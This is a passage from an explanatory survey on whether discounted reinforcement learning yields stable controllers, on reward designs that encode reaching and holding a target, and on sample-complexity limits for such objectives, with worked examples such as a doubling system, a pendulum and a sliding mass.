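where $\alpha$ and $\chi$ are zero at zero and increasing. Away from the target, $W$ falls unless the stage cost is large enough to make up for it. Since $W$ cannot fall below zero, a run that stays away from the target must keep incurring cost. The whirling rod satisfies this, because a moment later it is no longer at the top. So do the position-only rewards with which Zhang and colleagues trained some of their policies.

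Postoyan and colleagues also assume controllability, meaning that a function of the distance to the target bounds the optimal cost for every $\gamma$. From the two assumptions they prove practical stability, with the discount factor as the tuning parameter. Postoyan (2021) gives a version for controllers that plan a limited number of steps ahead. The engineer first chooses how far from the target a run may start and how large a leftover error $\delta$ is acceptable. Every such run then meets the bound for practical stability with that $\delta$, provided the discount factor is above a threshold $\gamma^*$ and the controller plans far enough ahead. A wider range of starting states or a smaller leftover error may need a higher threshold. The conference paper *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* describes the same result as preservation of stability, meaning that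 if the undiscounted optimum is stable from every starting state, the discounted one keeps that property in this practical sense.

Some costs have no target in them at all. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, handle many of these by changing the cost without changing the optimal runs. Take a steady state $x_e$ with steady action $u_e$, and a bounded function $\lambda$ of the state, and define

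$$\tilde c(x,u) = c(x,u) - c(x_e,u_e) + \lambda(x) - \gamma\lambda(x')$$

Along a run, consecutive $\lambda$ terms cancel, leaving only $\lambda(x_0)$, which does not depend on the policy. If some $\lambda$ makes $\tilde c$ positive everywhere except at $x_e$, the problem is strictly dissipative, and the earlier argument applies to $\tilde c$.

Gaitsgory and colleagues give the example of the doubling system with the cost $u^2$ alone, for which doing nothing was optimal and the state blew up. They add the constraint that the state must stay between −1 and 1. Doing nothing would now break the constraint, and the optimal policy multiplies the state by $1/(2\gamma)$ at each step. The system is therefore stable for every $\gamma$ above one half, although the cost does not penalise the state.

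Another example is a simulated chemical reactor whose reward is the output of one product, its concentration times the flow rate. The best steady state has the reactor at 128.5 °C. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the runs settle about 0.001 from that steady state in the simulation's scaled units, and with 0.9 or 0.8 they settle visibly further away. A reward for production can therefore bring a plant to rest, but only where production is best, even if the operator wants a different temperature.

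### How much too strict the tests are

In simple linear systems, anyone can compute exactly when the optimal policy is stable and compare that with what the tests require.

| System | Condition tested | Test passes for γ above | Optimal policy is actually stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling state | Postoyan and colleagues' bound | 0.809 | γ above 1/3 |
| One doubling state | Remaining cost against the cheapest stage cost | 0.75 | γ above 1/3 |
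| Two coupled doubling states | Remaining cost against the cheapest stage cost | 0.846 | γ above about 0.311 |
| Two coupled doubling states | Remaining cost against the actual stage cost | 0.334 | γ above about 0.311 |
| Two states, one actuator | Remaining cost against the actual stage cost | 0.97 | γ below 0.02 or above 0.12 |
| Two states, one actuator | Relaxed matrix test | 0.30 | γ below 0.02 or above 0.12 |

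The figure of 0.809 equals $P/(1+P)$ with the undiscounted $P = 4.24$, and comes from replacing $V(x')$ with the looser upper bound $V(x)/\gamma$ in the derivation. The other condition for the doubling system is less precise because it leaves out the cost of the action. When $\gamma$ is 0.4 in the coupled system, the remaining cost is up to 5.34 times the lowest stage cost but only 1.45 times the stage cost that the optimal policy actually incurs. The proof of stability needs a ratio below 1.67, so it works only with the actual stage cost. An engineer has to know the optimal policy to calculate that cost.

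Even the comparison with the actual cost can be far off. The system with one actuator, whose optimum is stable, then unstable, then stable again as $\gamma$ rises, comes from de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*. Between 0.12 and 0.97 the optimal policy brings every run to zero, but $V$ rises at some states on the way. de Brusse and colleagues therefore look for tests in which $V$ need not fall. In the matrix notation of LQR, the usual condition and their relaxed one are

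$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{$V$ falls:}\quad & Q + K^\top R K - (1-\gamma)P \succ 0\\
\text{relaxed:}\quad & Q + \gamma^2 P B R^{-1} B^\top P - (1-\gamma)P \succ 0
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\succ 0$ means that the quadratic form is positive for every state except zero. The proof of the relaxed test supposes that some part of the state fails to decay under the optimal policy and derives a contradiction from the Riccati equation. It uses no Lyapunov function.

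Their exact test also uses Lyapunov functions but allows a correction, replacing $\gamma V(x)$ with $\gamma V(x) + x^\top X x$. The optimal policy is stable if and only if some symmetric matrix $X$ makes this sum a Lyapunov function, and $X$ may be negative in some directions. For a known linear system, computing the eigenvalues is quicker. de Brusse and colleagues intend the test for learning, where an algorithm already estimates the value function and an engineer would like to use it to prove stability.

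Failing the usual test is weak evidence of instability. In the one-actuator system, the effective horizon only has to exceed 1.14 steps for stability, while the test requires 33.

### Discounting and network error as disturbances

*Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2026) proves that the unmodified discounted objective guarantees practical stability in deterministic problems with continuous control. De Priester and Sanfelice accept that changes to the algorithm are valuable for safety while a policy is still exploring, but they argue that changing the objective is often unnecessary to make the finished policy stable.

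The proof starts from an ideal controller and treats every difference between it and the trained network as a disturbance. One disturbance comes from discounting, since the discounted optimum differs from the undiscounted one, and the other is the network's approximation error. Input-to-state stability, the standard tool for such arguments, bounds how far a disturbance of limited size can push a stable system from its target. The run therefore ends in a neighbourhood of the target set. This neighbourhood shrinks to the target set itself as first the approximation error goes to zero and then the discount factor goes to 1.

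An invented example has both disturbances. A platform sinks by one centimetre per step unless a motor raises it. The platform's height $x$, in centimetres, should be zero:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k - 1, \qquad c_k = x_k^2 + 10\,u_k^2$$

Holding the platform at any height takes the same action, $u = 1$. Yet the discounted optimum doesn't settle at zero. Letting the platform sag a little saves effort now, and discounting makes the later penalty for the sag count for less. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the height at which it settles:

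$$\bar x = -\,\frac{10\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

The platform sits 1.1 cm too low for $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.1 cm for 0.99 and 0.01 cm for 0.999. If a network imitates the optimal policy but makes every action 0.05 cm too small, the platform sinks a further 0.19 cm with $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 almost removes the error from discounting but leaves the error from the network unchanged.

If each action of a policy is worse than the best available one by up to $\varepsilon$, measured in discounted cost, the total loss over a run can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so raising $\gamma$ without also improving the network may produce a worse policy.

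The conditions for such a guarantee come partly from de Priester and Sanfelice's setting and partly from the kind of control theory they build on. Proofs in that theory require that the cost function reflect the target and that some policy can drive the system there.

| Condition | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| The same action in the same state always has the same effect | A simulated pendulum | Gusts of wind, noisy sensors |
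| A run that stays away from the target keeps losing reward | Rewards that fall with distance, as for the pendulum and the tokamak | A point per step for not falling over; a reward for forward speed |
| Holding the target costs nothing | An upright pendulum | A hovering drone with a penalty on thrust |
| From every starting state, some policy reaches the target at limited total cost | The pendulum | A robot that cannot get up after a fall |
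| The network is close to optimal at every state along the run | Small systems whose optimum an engineer can compute | A policy with a high average return that fails from a few starting states |
| γ is close enough to 1 | Fast instabilities, cheap actuation | Slow instabilities, late consequences |

Some failures do little harm. The drone behaves like the platform and hovers slightly too low. A reward of one point per step for not falling over doesn't distinguish an upright pole from one that leans within the permitted angle, so it can at most ensure that the pole stays within that angle. This is enough if the operator's target is only that the pole doesn't fall.

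The guarantee is weaker for systems with random disturbances. Under similar assumptions, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove practical recurrence in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. This means that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target but may leave in between. In terms of the operator's three demands, the policy is guaranteed to reach the region repeatedly but not to hold the state there.

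The condition on the network is the hardest to meet, because the proof needs a bound on the network's error along every run, while training improves an average over starting states. The imaginary policy that raised the pendulum from 95% of starting states is consistent with the theorem, because it is far from optimal at the states where it fails. A high average return would not reveal this. De Priester and Sanfelice make a good case that the discounted objective itself isn't at fault, but they leave open how to tell whether a particular network is close enough to the optimum. That takes a certificate or tests of that network.

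A policy that trained in a simulator faces one more disturbance, because the real machine differs from the model. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, extend the value-decrease argument to this case for quadratic costs. Let $B$ be a constant such that the undiscounted optimal cost is at most $B$ times the penalty on the current state. The controller that is optimal for the model also stabilises the real system if

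$$B(1-\gamma) + B\kappa < 1$$

where $\kappa$ is zero for a perfect model and grows with the mismatch. Discounting and model error draw on the same margin. For the doubling system $B$ is 4.24, so $\gamma = 0.9$ uses up 42% of the margin and $\gamma = 0.99$ only 4%. Discounting also has a benefit, because it reduces the build-up of errors along the predicted run and so makes $\kappa$ smaller. Moldenhauer and colleagues demonstrate that a discount can increase the mismatch their bounds allow. They assume that the model is exact at the target. If it isn't, practical stability is again the best they can offer.

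### Rewards built from a Lyapunov function

Setting the discount factor as high as possible may be safer, but it makes learning harder. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) says a main reason for discounting's popularity is that it makes the update behind many learning algorithms a contraction. This means each update shrinks the error in the estimated values by at least the factor $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.999$ this guaranteed rate is very slow, and the algorithm may need far more data, which is a serious obstacle when the data come from a real robot.

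Westenbroek and colleagues therefore change the cost so that a low discount factor becomes safe. They start from a control Lyapunov function, a function $L$ of the state that some available action can always reduce, and add its change to the stage cost:

$$\tilde c(x,u) = c(x,u) + L(x') - L(x)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the optimal policies are the same as before. With $\gamma = 0$ the policy is chosen to reduce both $L$ and the stage cost over the next step only.

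The doubling system shows how much this can help. Take $L = wx^2$. The same calculation that gave the threshold of 1/3 now gives

$$\gamma^* = \frac{1-w}{3-w}$$

for $w$ below 1. With $w = 0.5$ the threshold falls to 0.2, and when $w$ is greater than 1 the optimal policy is stable for every discount factor, including zero. If $L$ equals the undiscounted optimal cost, $4.24x^2$, the optimal policy doesn't depend on $\gamma$ at all. The size of $w$ matters because $x^2$ is a control Lyapunov function at any scale, but a small multiple of it carries too little weight against the penalty on the action.

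Nobody knows an exact Lyapunov function for a real robot, so Westenbroek and colleagues use approximate ones and use reinforcement learning to correct them. For a cart with a pole, they took the value function from an ordinary training run in simulation and used it as $L$ on the real machine. They then learned a robust swing-up controller from one ten-second run on the hardware. For the A1, a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom, they designed $L$ by hand from a very simplified linear model and learned a precise tracking controller from five minutes of real data. In both cases the learning refined an existing controller, so these times don't describe training from scratch.

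A Lyapunov function measures the distance to a fixed target. For a robot that follows a changing path, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, use a contraction metric instead. This is a matrix $M(x)$ that measures the small separation $\delta x$ between two neighbouring runs as $\delta x^\top M(x)\,\delta x$. If that quantity shrinks at the rate $2\lambda$ everywhere, then

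$$\lVert \delta x(t)\rVert \le \sqrt{\overline m/\underline m}\;\lVert \delta x(0)\rVert\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\overline m$ and $\underline m$ bound the eigenvalues of $M$ from above and below. All runs converge to each other, and therefore to the reference path if it is itself a possible run. The square root allows for overshoot. With a ratio of 9, for example, two runs may move three times as far apart before they come together.

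Earlier methods trained a network to satisfy the contraction condition at each state separately and ignored the total tracking error. Cho and colleagues first learn a model of the dynamics, then train two networks together. One produces a metric, and the other is the policy, which maximises a discounted reward defined by that metric. They prove that the optimal policy makes trajectories converge to each other. Exponential convergence is also possible if the designer adjusts the discount factor, but this somewhat reduces long-term performance. In four simulated tasks, from a car with four state variables to a quadrotor with ten, the method tracked paths better than established alternatives. Cho and colleagues also ran the method on a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged walker.

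Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove the strongest result about discounting. Their stage cost is

$$c(x,u) = \beta L(x) + \rho\,\big[L(x') - L(x) + \lambda L(x)\big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values by zero, so the second term penalises any step on which $L$ falls by less than the fraction $\lambda$. By assumption, some controller always achieves that fall. Under it the penalty is zero and each step leaves at most $1-\lambda$ times the previous value of $L$, so the optimal cost satisfies

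$$V(x) \le \frac{\beta L(x)}{1-\gamma(1-\lambda)}$$

The stage cost is at least $\beta L(x)$, so $C = 1/(1-\gamma(1-\lambda))$. This is smaller than $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy is always stable, at least for starting states close enough to the target, and $V$ shrinks by the fraction $\lambda$ per step. The proof does not use the penalty term. The threshold disappears because the cost is proportional to a function that can fall at every step, with no overshoot.

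Engineers rarely train on that cost unmodified. Olkin and colleagues also analyse the reward used in practice, which is $\beta e^{-L/s^2}$ for a chosen width $s$, minus a clipped version of the penalty and a further penalty on the action. The exponential is nearly flat far from the target, so a small reduction in $L$ there adds almost no reward, and their stability guarantee again requires $\gamma$ to exceed a threshold. If $L$ can fall by 2% per step and the penalty on the action is ignored, $\gamma$ must be above 0.9885 for starting states with $L$ up to $s^2$, and above 0.9969 for $L$ up to $2s^2$. The common choice of 0.99 does not meet the second threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy that fails it may still be stable.

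A policy trained with these practical rewards kept a double integrator, a mass that a force pushes along a line, within the predicted bound in runs from 2,000 random starting states. A Unitree G1 humanoid, trained to walk in simulation, also converged from standing still to the intended gait. The theorem doesn't cover the humanoid, because its feet strike the ground and its target is a repeating cycle instead of a point.

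## Can reaching and holding a target be written as an ordinary reward?

The unstable optima of the doubling system came from particular combinations of stage cost and discount factor, so some other reward might still describe the operator's task exactly. Several rewards do, each under different conditions and for a slightly different version of the task. The results on whether an algorithm can learn from such a reward with any guarantee are less encouraging.

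### A total cost that is finite only for runs that arrive

The simplest change is to drop the discount. Suppose the stage cost is zero on the target region and elsewhere is at least some increasing function $\alpha$ of the distance to it:

$$c(s,a) \ge \alpha\big(d_G(s)\big), \qquad \alpha(0)=0$$

If the costs along a run add up to a finite total, they must shrink to zero, and so must the distance to the target. A policy whose total cost is finite from every starting state therefore always brings the system to the target, even if the policy is far from optimal. A finite discounted total does not guarantee this. For example, in the doubling system with $\gamma = 0.2$, the discounted total was finite although the state grew without limit.

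This doesn't help if every policy has an infinite total, as with a drone that is penalised for thrust at every step it hovers. A finite total also doesn't ensure that small deviations stay small. The policy that responds to a nudge by letting the pendulum fall all the way round has a finite total but isn't stable.

When a system behaves randomly, the corresponding model is the stochastic shortest path problem. The run ends when the system reaches the target, and each step before that adds a penalty. If the penalty is 1, the expected total is the expected number of steps to the target. A policy is called proper if it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1991, for systems with finitely many states, that an optimal policy is proper if at least one proper policy exists and every improper policy has an infinite expected penalty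 from some state. The second condition always holds with a penalty of 1 per step, because a policy that may never reach the target takes an infinite expected number of steps.

In an invented example, a robot chooses between two routes to a target and receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it arrives. The short route reaches the target in one step with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for good. The long route takes twenty steps and never fails. Without discounting, the expected total penalty is infinite for the short route and 20 for the long one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, being stuck forever adds only 99, so the expected penalty is 5.95 for the short route and 18.2 for the long one. The long route is better only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.9973.

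### The probability of arrival

If every route has some chance of never reaching the target, every expected arrival time is infinite, so a penalty per step cannot rank the routes. The probability of arrival still can, and it can also be written as an ordinary return. With a reward of 1 on first arrival, 0 at all other times and no discounting, each run returns 1 or 0. The expected return is then the probability of arrival, which is 0.95 for the short route and 1 for the long one.

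With a discount, a run that arrives after $T$ steps returns $\gamma^T$ instead of 1. Since

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

a discounted reward on arrival ranks policies in exactly the same order as a discounted cost of 1 per step. Both favour the short route until $\gamma$ exceeds 0.9973. Only at $\gamma = 1$ do they separate, into the probability of arrival and the expected time.

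The undiscounted probability ignores time altogether, so a policy may put off its arrival indefinitely without losing anything. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, work with a deadline and a forbidden set. They want the probability that the system reaches the target by the deadline without first entering the forbidden set. Written directly, this is the expected maximum of a product of yes-or-no factors, while standard reinforcement learning needs a sum. So they change the description of the system:

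- The time remaining becomes an extra state variable.
- The target and the forbidden set become absorbing, so a run that enters either one stays there.
- The reward is 1 if the state is in the target when time runs out, and 0 in every other case.

The state is in the target at the deadline exactly when the run reached the target before entering the forbidden set. Only one term in the sum of rewards can be nonzero, and with $\gamma = 1$ the expected return equals the desired probability. The only approximation comes from the controller's time step.

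Holding can be written as a reward in a similar way. If everything outside a region is forbidden, and only that forbidden set is absorbing, the expected return is the probability that a run starting in the region stays there until the deadline. To reward arrival followed by holding, a designer could add one more variable that counts the steps since the system last entered the region, and give the reward only if that count is large enough at the end.

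Hoshino and Nakahira first test their method on a particle that moves along a line. The particle moves randomly, and the controller can add a drift of at most 1 in either direction. The goal is to reach position 2 within two units of time. The optimal policy is to push towards the target at full strength, and the exact probability of reaching it is known. From position 0, it is about 0.63. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found the right policy in all ten training runs, but its critic estimated the probability less accurately than the better alternatives. A method that fits the critic only to the differential equation for the probability failed in six of ten runs. Hoshino and Nakahira's method starts with TD3 and gradually introduces the equation. It produced a near-optimal policy and an accurate critic.

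The second test is a simulated car that must enter a controlled drift without spinning out or leaving the road. Training from widely spread starting states was ineffective at first because most runs never reached the target and so received no reward. Training had to start near the target and widen the range later. Even then, the final critic's predictions differed from the observed frequencies of arrival by about 0.24 (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), so a trained critic may estimate the probability badly even though the reward expresses it exactly.

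### Averages over an endless run

A deadline suits a manoeuvre better than a machine that has to hold its position for months. For tasks without an end, Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward per step,

$$\bar r(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ and $r_\pi(s)$ is its expected reward there. If one weights the discounted values by these shares, the discount factor drops out:

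$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v^\pi(s) = \bar r(\pi) \quad\text{for every } \gamma < 1$$

Common discounted algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state. They are guaranteed to maximise average reward only if $\gamma$ is above a critical value, which depends on how long actions take to have consequences. Nobody knows this delay beforehand. Algorithms for average reward don't need this critical value.

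For a noiseless linear system with a quadratic cost, the average cost separates stable policies from unstable ones. In the doubling system, every policy $u = -Kx$ with $K$ strictly between 1 and 3 has an average cost of zero, and every other choice of $K$ has a positive or infinite average. But all the stabilising policies tie, because what happens before the system settles doesn't affect the average. A pendulum that smashes the glass shelf on its way up and then balances forever still has the best possible average. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (Zanon, Gros and Palladino, 2021) describes a stricter criterion, bias optimality, which also minimises the total excess over the best average and so takes the early part of the run into account.

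Rare excursions are a more serious problem in safety-critical work. If the pendulum gets a reward of 1 inside the target region and 0 outside, it can fall every fifty minutes, take three seconds to fall and recover each time, and still average 0.999. An average of 0.9999 allows about 53 minutes a year outside the region, whether in one long excursion or thousands of short ones.

The wrong policy can even have the higher average. Suppose policy P keeps the rod in the target region 97% of the time but drops it every hundred seconds, forever. Policy Q holds the rod up permanently in 90% of runs and never raises it in the others. P has the higher average, 0.97 against 0.90, although it never holds the rod up permanently.

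*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) treats a broad class of requirements on endless runs, including "eventually always in the region". It proves that such a requirement can be turned into an average-reward problem with the same optimal policies if the reward uses a finite memory of the run so far, but not in general if the reward has no memory.

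### Allowing only stabilising policies

Zanon and colleagues keep the discounted cost and exclude every policy that doesn't stabilise the system. Since control theory has better tools for undiscounted problems, they first convert the cost. Let $V$ be the optimal discounted cost and $s'$ the next state, and define

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Under the optimal discounted policy, the Bellman equation makes $\tilde c$ equal to $V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. When these differences are summed along a run, the intermediate terms cancel in expectation, leaving $V(s_0)$ minus the limit of the expected $V(s_k)$. If that limit is the same constant from every start, the undiscounted total of $\tilde c$ differs from the discounted cost only by a constant. Other policies with the same limit have at least as large a total, so the optimal discounted policy also minimises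 the undiscounted total among these policies.

The restriction to stabilising policies is essential here. In the doubling system with $\gamma = 0.5$, the new cost is

$$\tilde c = x^2 + u^2 - 1.78\,(2x+u)^2$$

Doing nothing at $x = 1$ has a cost of −6.1, and because the state then doubles at every step, the total goes to minus infinity. Without the restriction, the policy with the lowest total cost would let the state grow without bound. The new cost also contains $V$, so a designer can't write it down before solving the original problem. It is useful only in theory, where it shows that an undiscounted controller can represent the discounted optimum whenever that optimum is stable.

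If the discounted optimum is unstable, allowing only stabilising policies changes the answer. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the discounted cost of a stabilising policy keeps falling as $K$ approaches 1, where the state no longer shrinks. No stabilising policy therefore has the lowest cost, so the designer has to set a margin, and the best policy will always be exactly at that margin. Requiring the state to shrink by at least 10% a step gives $K = 1.1$ and a cost of $2.64x^2$, which is 18% above the unrestricted optimum.

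In practice, Zanon and colleagues impose stability through model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies the first action and plans again. Learning adjusts the planner's costs, model and constraints, but only within ranges for which a standard theorem guarantees stability. The basic theorem assumes an exact model, but a robust version allows bounded errors and guarantees convergence to a set around the target.

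### Writing a settling time into the reward

Operators often specify a settling time, by which the system must be in the region, and a steady-state error, the offset that may remain. Engineers commonly tune the reward by hand until the policy meets both requirements. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses a sum of two bell-shaped rewards, one for the early response and one for the final accuracy. The usual quadratic penalty is nearly flat close to the target and can leave a noticeable offset. According to *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024), a penalty on the absolute error makes the motion jerky, while a penalty on the accumulated error, which grows as long as a small error persists, reduces the offset without large spikes.

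In *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023) call a run acceptable if it enters the target region by step $k_s$ and stays there up to step $k_p$. They shape the reward so that any run with a high enough return is guaranteed to be acceptable. Changing the reward in this way can also change which policy is optimal.

An invented reward shows how such a proof can work. Pay 1 for every step inside the region and 0 outside, except for a penalty of $p$ at each step on which the system has just left. A run that first enters after step $k_s$ earns at most $\gamma^{k_s+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With

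$$p = \frac{1-\gamma^{k_s+1}}{\gamma^{k_p}(1-\gamma)} - 1$$

a run that leaves by step $k_p$ can't earn more than that either. So any higher return proves that the run met both requirements, and a run that enters by step $k_s$ and stays for good always earns more.

Suppose the pendulum's rod must settle within five seconds and stay up until the ten-second mark, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and twenty steps a second. The penalty is about 475, and a run that only just meets the deadline and then holds earns 36.6, just above the threshold of 36.2. If the rod must stay up until the end of the first minute, the penalty rises to about 11 million, because discounting divides a penalty at that time by more than 170,000. In principle the method works for any finite holding time, but a network would have great difficulty learning from a reward with such large penalties.

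De Lellis and colleagues validated their procedure on a pendulum and a simulated lunar lander, using tables and neural networks. They define an acceptable policy for a single starting state, so meeting that definition does not guarantee that the policy is acceptable across a whole region of starting states.

### What a reward on states cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising expected total reward can capture everything people mean by goals. The paper considers systems with finitely many states and Markov rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier. Some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward. Suppose a system visits two states, with the same two actions available in each, and the task is to use each action in exactly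 one state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that uses the same action in both states is also optimal. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

These examples weren't especially contrived. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small systems, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. If none exists, enlarging the state may help. For example, if the state includes the robot's previous direction, a reward can depend on whether the robot repeats it.

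Reaching and holding is easier to express than these tasks, at least in a deterministic system with finitely many states. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step the system spends in the region. With $n$ states, a policy that holds the system in the region gets it there for good within $n$ steps, while under any other policy the system is outside at least once in every $n$ steps. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 that $1-\gamma$ is below roughly $1/n^2$, every policy that holds from a given start has a higher return than every policy that doesn't. For a thousand states, this means a discount factor of about 0.999999 in the worst case.

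Finding one reward that works across many systems is harder. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, prove something similar for linear control. They take a system with two state variables, one of which vanishes after a step while the other doubles. For any quadratic cost that penalises every state and action, and any $\gamma$ below 1/4, some way of connecting the actuators leaves the system controllable but makes the discounted optimum unstable. This is compatible with Zoboli and colleagues' result that suitable weights exist for any $\gamma$ above zero, because those weights depend on the system.

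*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express three kinds of task. Two of them matter in safety-critical control: tasks with several objectives, such as arrival and avoidance, and tasks in which the designer cares about risk as well as the average outcome.

### Requirements that no finite sample can settle

A designer who doesn't know the dynamics can't calculate how close to 1 the discount factor has to be, and collecting more data doesn't fully solve this. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about endless runs, in which the pendulum task is "eventually always up". A "probably approximately correct" guarantee would mean that, in every environment, the algorithm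 very probably returns a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the system and the desired accuracy and confidence. The paper proves that such a guarantee is possible only for requirements that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, which excludes both "eventually reach the target" and "never enter the forbidden set".

The argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. The system waits in one state and has two actions. One action leads to the target with probability $p$ per step, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing changes. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the learner sees the system leave the waiting state, it can only guess. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, it needs at least

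$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 230 samples if $p$ is 0.01 and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know $p$, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem, the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

Discounted reward avoids the problem only because it gives little weight to late events. With a reward of 1 on arrival, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p$ at one in a million, the right action is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one nothing. A learner that picks the wrong action is therefore almost optimal, even though its probability of ever arriving is 0 instead of 1.

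Setting a deadline avoids the impossibility result. Hoshino and Nakahira's probability and De Lellis and colleagues' acceptable runs both concern a fixed number of steps, so Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to them. Knowing something about the environment in advance can also avoid it. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a finite bound on the number of samples that includes a recurrence time, roughly how long a run has to be before it shows the system's long-term behaviour. In the two environments above, this time grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so the algorithm doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

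Two more recent papers prove guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited data, and neither gives a criterion for when to stop learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) repeatedly refine an estimate of the smallest transition probability and prove that the learned policy eventually becomes exactly optimal. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) proves its guarantee without building a model of the system, but assumes that no policy can keep the system circulating forever within a set of states.

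Certifying a finished policy runs into the same obstacle. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that samples alone can't certify arrival with probability 1, because a very rare transition to a trap may not have appeared yet. A known lower limit on the transition probabilities makes it possible to certify arrival by bounding the expected arrival time. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, for example, the chance that a thousand trials of an action miss a particular transition is below 1 in 20,000. A real machine with continuous states and noise usually has no such lower limit, so an engineer has to get the missing knowledge from physics or a model.

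Linear dynamics are one such source of knowledge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that raising the discount factor to 1 in stages stabilises an unknown linear system after a polynomial number of simulated runs. The bound on the number of runs depends on the optimal undiscounted cost, so it is larger for systems that are harder to stabilise. For smooth nonlinear systems, they prove the same only near the target, where the dynamics are almost linear.

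## How are policies trained to reach and hold a target directly?

Some training methods define their objective in terms of the target instead of a discounted sum of rewards. Before choosing one, the designer has to decide whether the system must stay in the target region or only reach it.

So and Fan's sliding mass shows the difference between reaching a target and holding it. Suppose the mass weighs one kilogram, slides without friction, and has a motor that can push it either way with at most one newton. The target is the position $p = 1$ metre, at any speed. The fastest way to get there from rest at $p = 0$ is to push at full force, which takes 1.41 seconds, and the mass arrives moving at 1.41 metres per second. If the controller then always pushes at full force back towards the target, the mass travels on to $p = 2$ before it turns round. It keeps swinging between 0 and 2, crossing the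 target every 2.83 seconds. The fastest way to reach the target and stay there is to push at full force to the halfway point and then brake at full force. The mass then takes two seconds to arrive, but it is at rest and stays there.

If there is a wall at $p = 1.5$, the fast controller hits it at one metre per second. It still meets the usual "reach-avoid" requirement, which only forbids collisions until the system first reaches the target. That requirement is wrong for a machine that has to settle, but it is sometimes what an operator wants. For example, a self-driving car may have to stay out of an intersection only until cross traffic can see it.

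So and Fan note that reaching and holding give similar results if the system can rest at every state in the target. For the mass, adding "at zero speed" to the target is enough to meet this condition. For a complicated nonlinear system, the designer may not know where the system can rest, or whether it can rest anywhere in the target.

### Scoring a run by its best and worst moments

The basic method for reaching comes from Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. It describes the task by two margins. The target margin $\ell(s)$ is positive outside the target region and zero or negative inside. The danger margin $h(s)$ is positive in the forbidden set and zero or negative elsewhere. The score of a run is

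$$\min_{\tau \ge 0}\ \max\Big\{\ell(s_\tau),\ \max_{k \le \tau} h(s_k)\Big\}$$

For each possible stopping time $\tau$, the formula takes the larger of the target margin at that time and the worst danger margin up to then. The score is the smallest of these values over all stopping times. It is zero or negative exactly when the run reaches the target without entering the forbidden set first.

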